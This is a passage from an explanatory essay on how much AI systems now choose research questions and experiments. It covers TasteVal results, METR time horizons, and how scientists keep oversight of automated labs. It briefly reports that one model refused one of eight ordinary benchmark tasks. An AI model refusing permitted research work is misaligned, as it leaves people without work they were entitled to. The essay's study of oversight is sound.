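The researchers chose the disease and ran the experiments, but Robin proposed the approach and at least one of the main experiments. The researchers could have refused its suggestions. The best measure of how much they directed the work would be how often they refused and what they tried instead.

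Another test of Co-Scientist covered only hypothesis generation. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years working out how bacteria pass DNA between species. They withheld their results from Co-Scientist and gave it only public information. In about two days it reached essentially the same explanation. The microbiologist Tiago Costa compared this to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark. But the Imperial team had already decided that the question was worth years of work, and they could recognise the right answer because they had already found it themselves.

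### The column that Kosmos ignored

Kosmos, another AI research system, analyses data that scientists give it. According to 科技日报, a molecular geneticist at Stanford gave it a dataset with 30 million rows. At first Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. She corrected it, and the new analysis revealed a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

Oversight worked here because she knew what the column meant. Similarly, in the stock fund experiment, noticing what the AI analysts had left out required knowing how human analysts work. A scientist who had always left such data to an AI might have found nothing wrong with the first analysis. But this is a single case that people hear about because it ended well, and nobody can count the cases in which both the AI and the scientist missed such a column.

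People also still correct AI at the laboratory bench. In July 2026, researchers asked Biomni, a system from the start-up Phylo, to design a gene-editing experiment. It planned everything from the DNA sequence to the final check but did not carry out the experiment. Ross King, a computational biologist who builds robot scientists, told 科技日报 that AI protocols look complete but are often unreliable, like a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. LabOS, which Le Cong developed with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, is meant to address this problem with smart glasses. The experimenter remains in control, but the AI watches and checks their work, giving guidance and warning them when the experiment goes off course.

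### A robot that picks its own questions about yeast

King's own group has gone furthest in letting a machine choose research questions. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes the group's robot scientist, which combines language models and automated reasoning with an automated laboratory. The system starts from a very large body of knowledge about baker's yeast, including its genes, its metabolism and earlier studies. It identifies biological questions, recommends experiments to answer them, evaluates the results and updates its knowledge before the next round. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says that people could not work from so much information.

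King and Tiukova say the purpose is to take over the more routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments. People would still set priorities, interpret results in a wider context, develop research programmes and enforce ethical rules. This division is sensible for yeast, since people chose the organism and a poor question wastes little more than laboratory time. But a research programme consists partly of small questions. If the robot investigates 500 questions about metabolism and none about ageing, it has influenced what the field will know about yeast, even though nobody asked it to set priorities.

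### Better than experts at choosing experiments

AI research is easier to automate than biology because most of its experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments in this field. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results, and it measured the last two.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new open-ended tasks, such as selecting a language model's training data. The model under test only describes experiments in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.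 The experts had the same limits and the same AI coder, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, M:

M = computing hours the expert needed to reach a score / computing hours the AI needed to reach it

M is 2 if the AI took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average M of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match what took the best expert 40. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

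M has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling about every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The speed at which AI reaches good results is therefore improving much faster than the results themselves.

This is strong evidence against the belief that humans will keep deciding what to try next. The experts were well qualified, the AI had to beat the best of them on each task, and the scores came from experimental results rather than opinion. The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. This weakness matters for more than efficiency, because Rudner thought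 scientists could not avoid judging how much evidence is enough.

The AI systems were not inventive either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions also contained no new components, so people had no advantage here. About 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, and 8 per cent modified a known component.

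TasteVal does not test the two higher levels, because people set every task and supplied a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the score on four of the tasks. The multipliers of two models then fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison had seen their scores. With the score hidden, the models built their own tests of progress in almost every run. Most real research has no official score, so an AI told to make a model "more helpful" would have to decide what that means, just as the stock fund agents had to decide how to measure volume.

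### Choosing the research question

The table shows who made each choice in these cases, along with the A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley.

| Case | Overall aim | Research question | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | People | AI proposed, people selected | People |
| Robin, eye disease | People | AI proposed | AI proposed, people carried out |
| Kosmos, DNA data | People | AI explored the data, a person redirected it | None, since the data already existed |
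| A-Lab, new materials | People | People | AI proposed, people decided |
| Chalmers, yeast | People | AI | AI |
| TasteVal | People | People | AI |

People chose the overall aim in each case. In several cases AI chose the research question, but it is harder to tell whether it chooses questions well, because an answer may take years.

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, produces its own ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. People had given the system the workshop's theme and picked which three of its papers to submit. Passing review shows the work was acceptable, which is a much lower standard than being worth doing.

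Two direct comparisons suggest that people are still ahead at this level. The evaluator METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to choose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices on about 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

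Both tests measure whether an AI shares the preferences of human researchers, whereas TasteVal measured results. An AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. But if people are supposed to direct research towards what they care about, agreement with them has some value in itself.

Human judges rate AI more favourably on the choice of the next step. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, relays an Anthropic finding from real research sessions. Judges preferred the AI's proposed next step to the researcher's in 50 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60 per cent with a Claude Mythos model.

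AI companies describe their own research in similar terms. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have a full automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. That supervision could involve much less than choosing which ideas to pursue.

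AI is weak at choosing research questions partly because training works best on answers a computer can check, and it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was a good one. Humans may therefore keep choosing the questions for longer than they keep choosing the experiments, but this is no reason to think they always will.

### How fast the boundary is moving

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. They were about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

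AI is improving faster than the tests used to measure it. Before the update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks too. *We're Actually Running Out of Benchmarks to Upper Bound AI*, another LessWrong post, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

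The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Horizons on test tasks are also a poor guide to ordinary research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that for tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than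 those inside Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts that treat a test horizon as a measure of useful work, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped. If models learn best from clear scores, they should progress more slowly on messy tasks.

The public also has limited means of checking how much AI contributes to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.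 METR disclosed the removal, so readers know that they cannot check this evidence themselves.

### Does AI narrow the range of research?

If many laboratories ask the same AI what to study, science could become narrower even though each laboratory still chooses for itself. Suppose 100 laboratories each pick one of 200 good questions at random. Together they will study about 79 different questions. If they instead all pick from the same AI-written list of 30, they will study about 29.

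The largest relevant study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other research. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers, so they may benefit personally even as the range of topics narrows. But these scientists mostly used AI to analyse data, not to suggest research questions. AI is also most useful on topics with plentiful data, which might have attracted many researchers even without AI.

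There is less evidence about AI that proposes research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with what human researchers later published in four fields. The proposals could draw on as wide a range of literature as a human research community does, which is evidence against the example's assumption that every laboratory gets the same short list. But the models reached only 18 per cent of the human level on a measure of how well their ideas matched those in human papers. Their proposals included a field's tasks and methods but rarely its concrete approaches.

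Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the low match was not a sign of AI finding good ideas that people had missed. Reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but their ratings are still a reason not to count unusual proposals as useful variety.

*IdeaTaste* also complicates the pattern in the table. It found AI weaker at concrete plans than at broad directions, while TasteVal found it very good at choosing concrete experiments. Feedback probably explains the difference, because the models in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while *IdeaTaste* judged plans before anyone had tried them.

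AI can also widen the range of ideas a single laboratory considers. Dewpoint Therapeutics was trying to dissolve certain droplet-like clusters of molecules in cells. Co-Scientist suggested gluing them together instead, which might stop cells from reading the MYC gene, and the researchers found the idea attractive, according to 科技日报. This helps Dewpoint, but if ten rival companies got the same suggestion, the field could still end up with less variety in its research.

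### More experiments than anyone can read

In biology, the labor that experiments require still protects human choice to some extent, because somebody has to decide whether a test is worth weeks of a technician's time. Automated laboratories remove much of that pressure. At the A-Lab, robots work through the night while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how, if a rack jams, a sleeping graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix it from bed. Unlike a jam, which attracts attention by stopping the work, a wrong interpretation may go unnoticed and shape every experiment until morning.

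In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported in Nature that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. The scientists had set the laboratory's direction, but this did not ensure that they interpreted its results correctly.

Nobody can direct thousands of experiments one at a time. Besides setting aims and limits in advance, people can require the system to keep good records and to stop when it gets an unexpected result. Zitnik and colleagues want AI to keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Such a record would let a scientist trace a surprising claim back to its source without reading everything else. AI-written summaries save more time, but readers can't see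 what the summaries leave out. Anthropic's staff already face this problem with their agents.

Reading a random sample avoids that problem, at least for common faults. If a share f of experiments contains a certain fault and a scientist reads n reports chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the fault is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a system runs 2,000 experiments a week and a scientist reads 100 of the full reports. If 2 per cent of the experiments have a particular fault, the chance that it appears in her sample is 87 per cent. If only one in 1,000 has it, the chance is about 10 per cent. A mistake like the ignored column in the Kosmos case could affect every analysis, so a scientist who knew why the column mattered might notice it in a single report, while one who didn't could miss it even after reading all 2,000.
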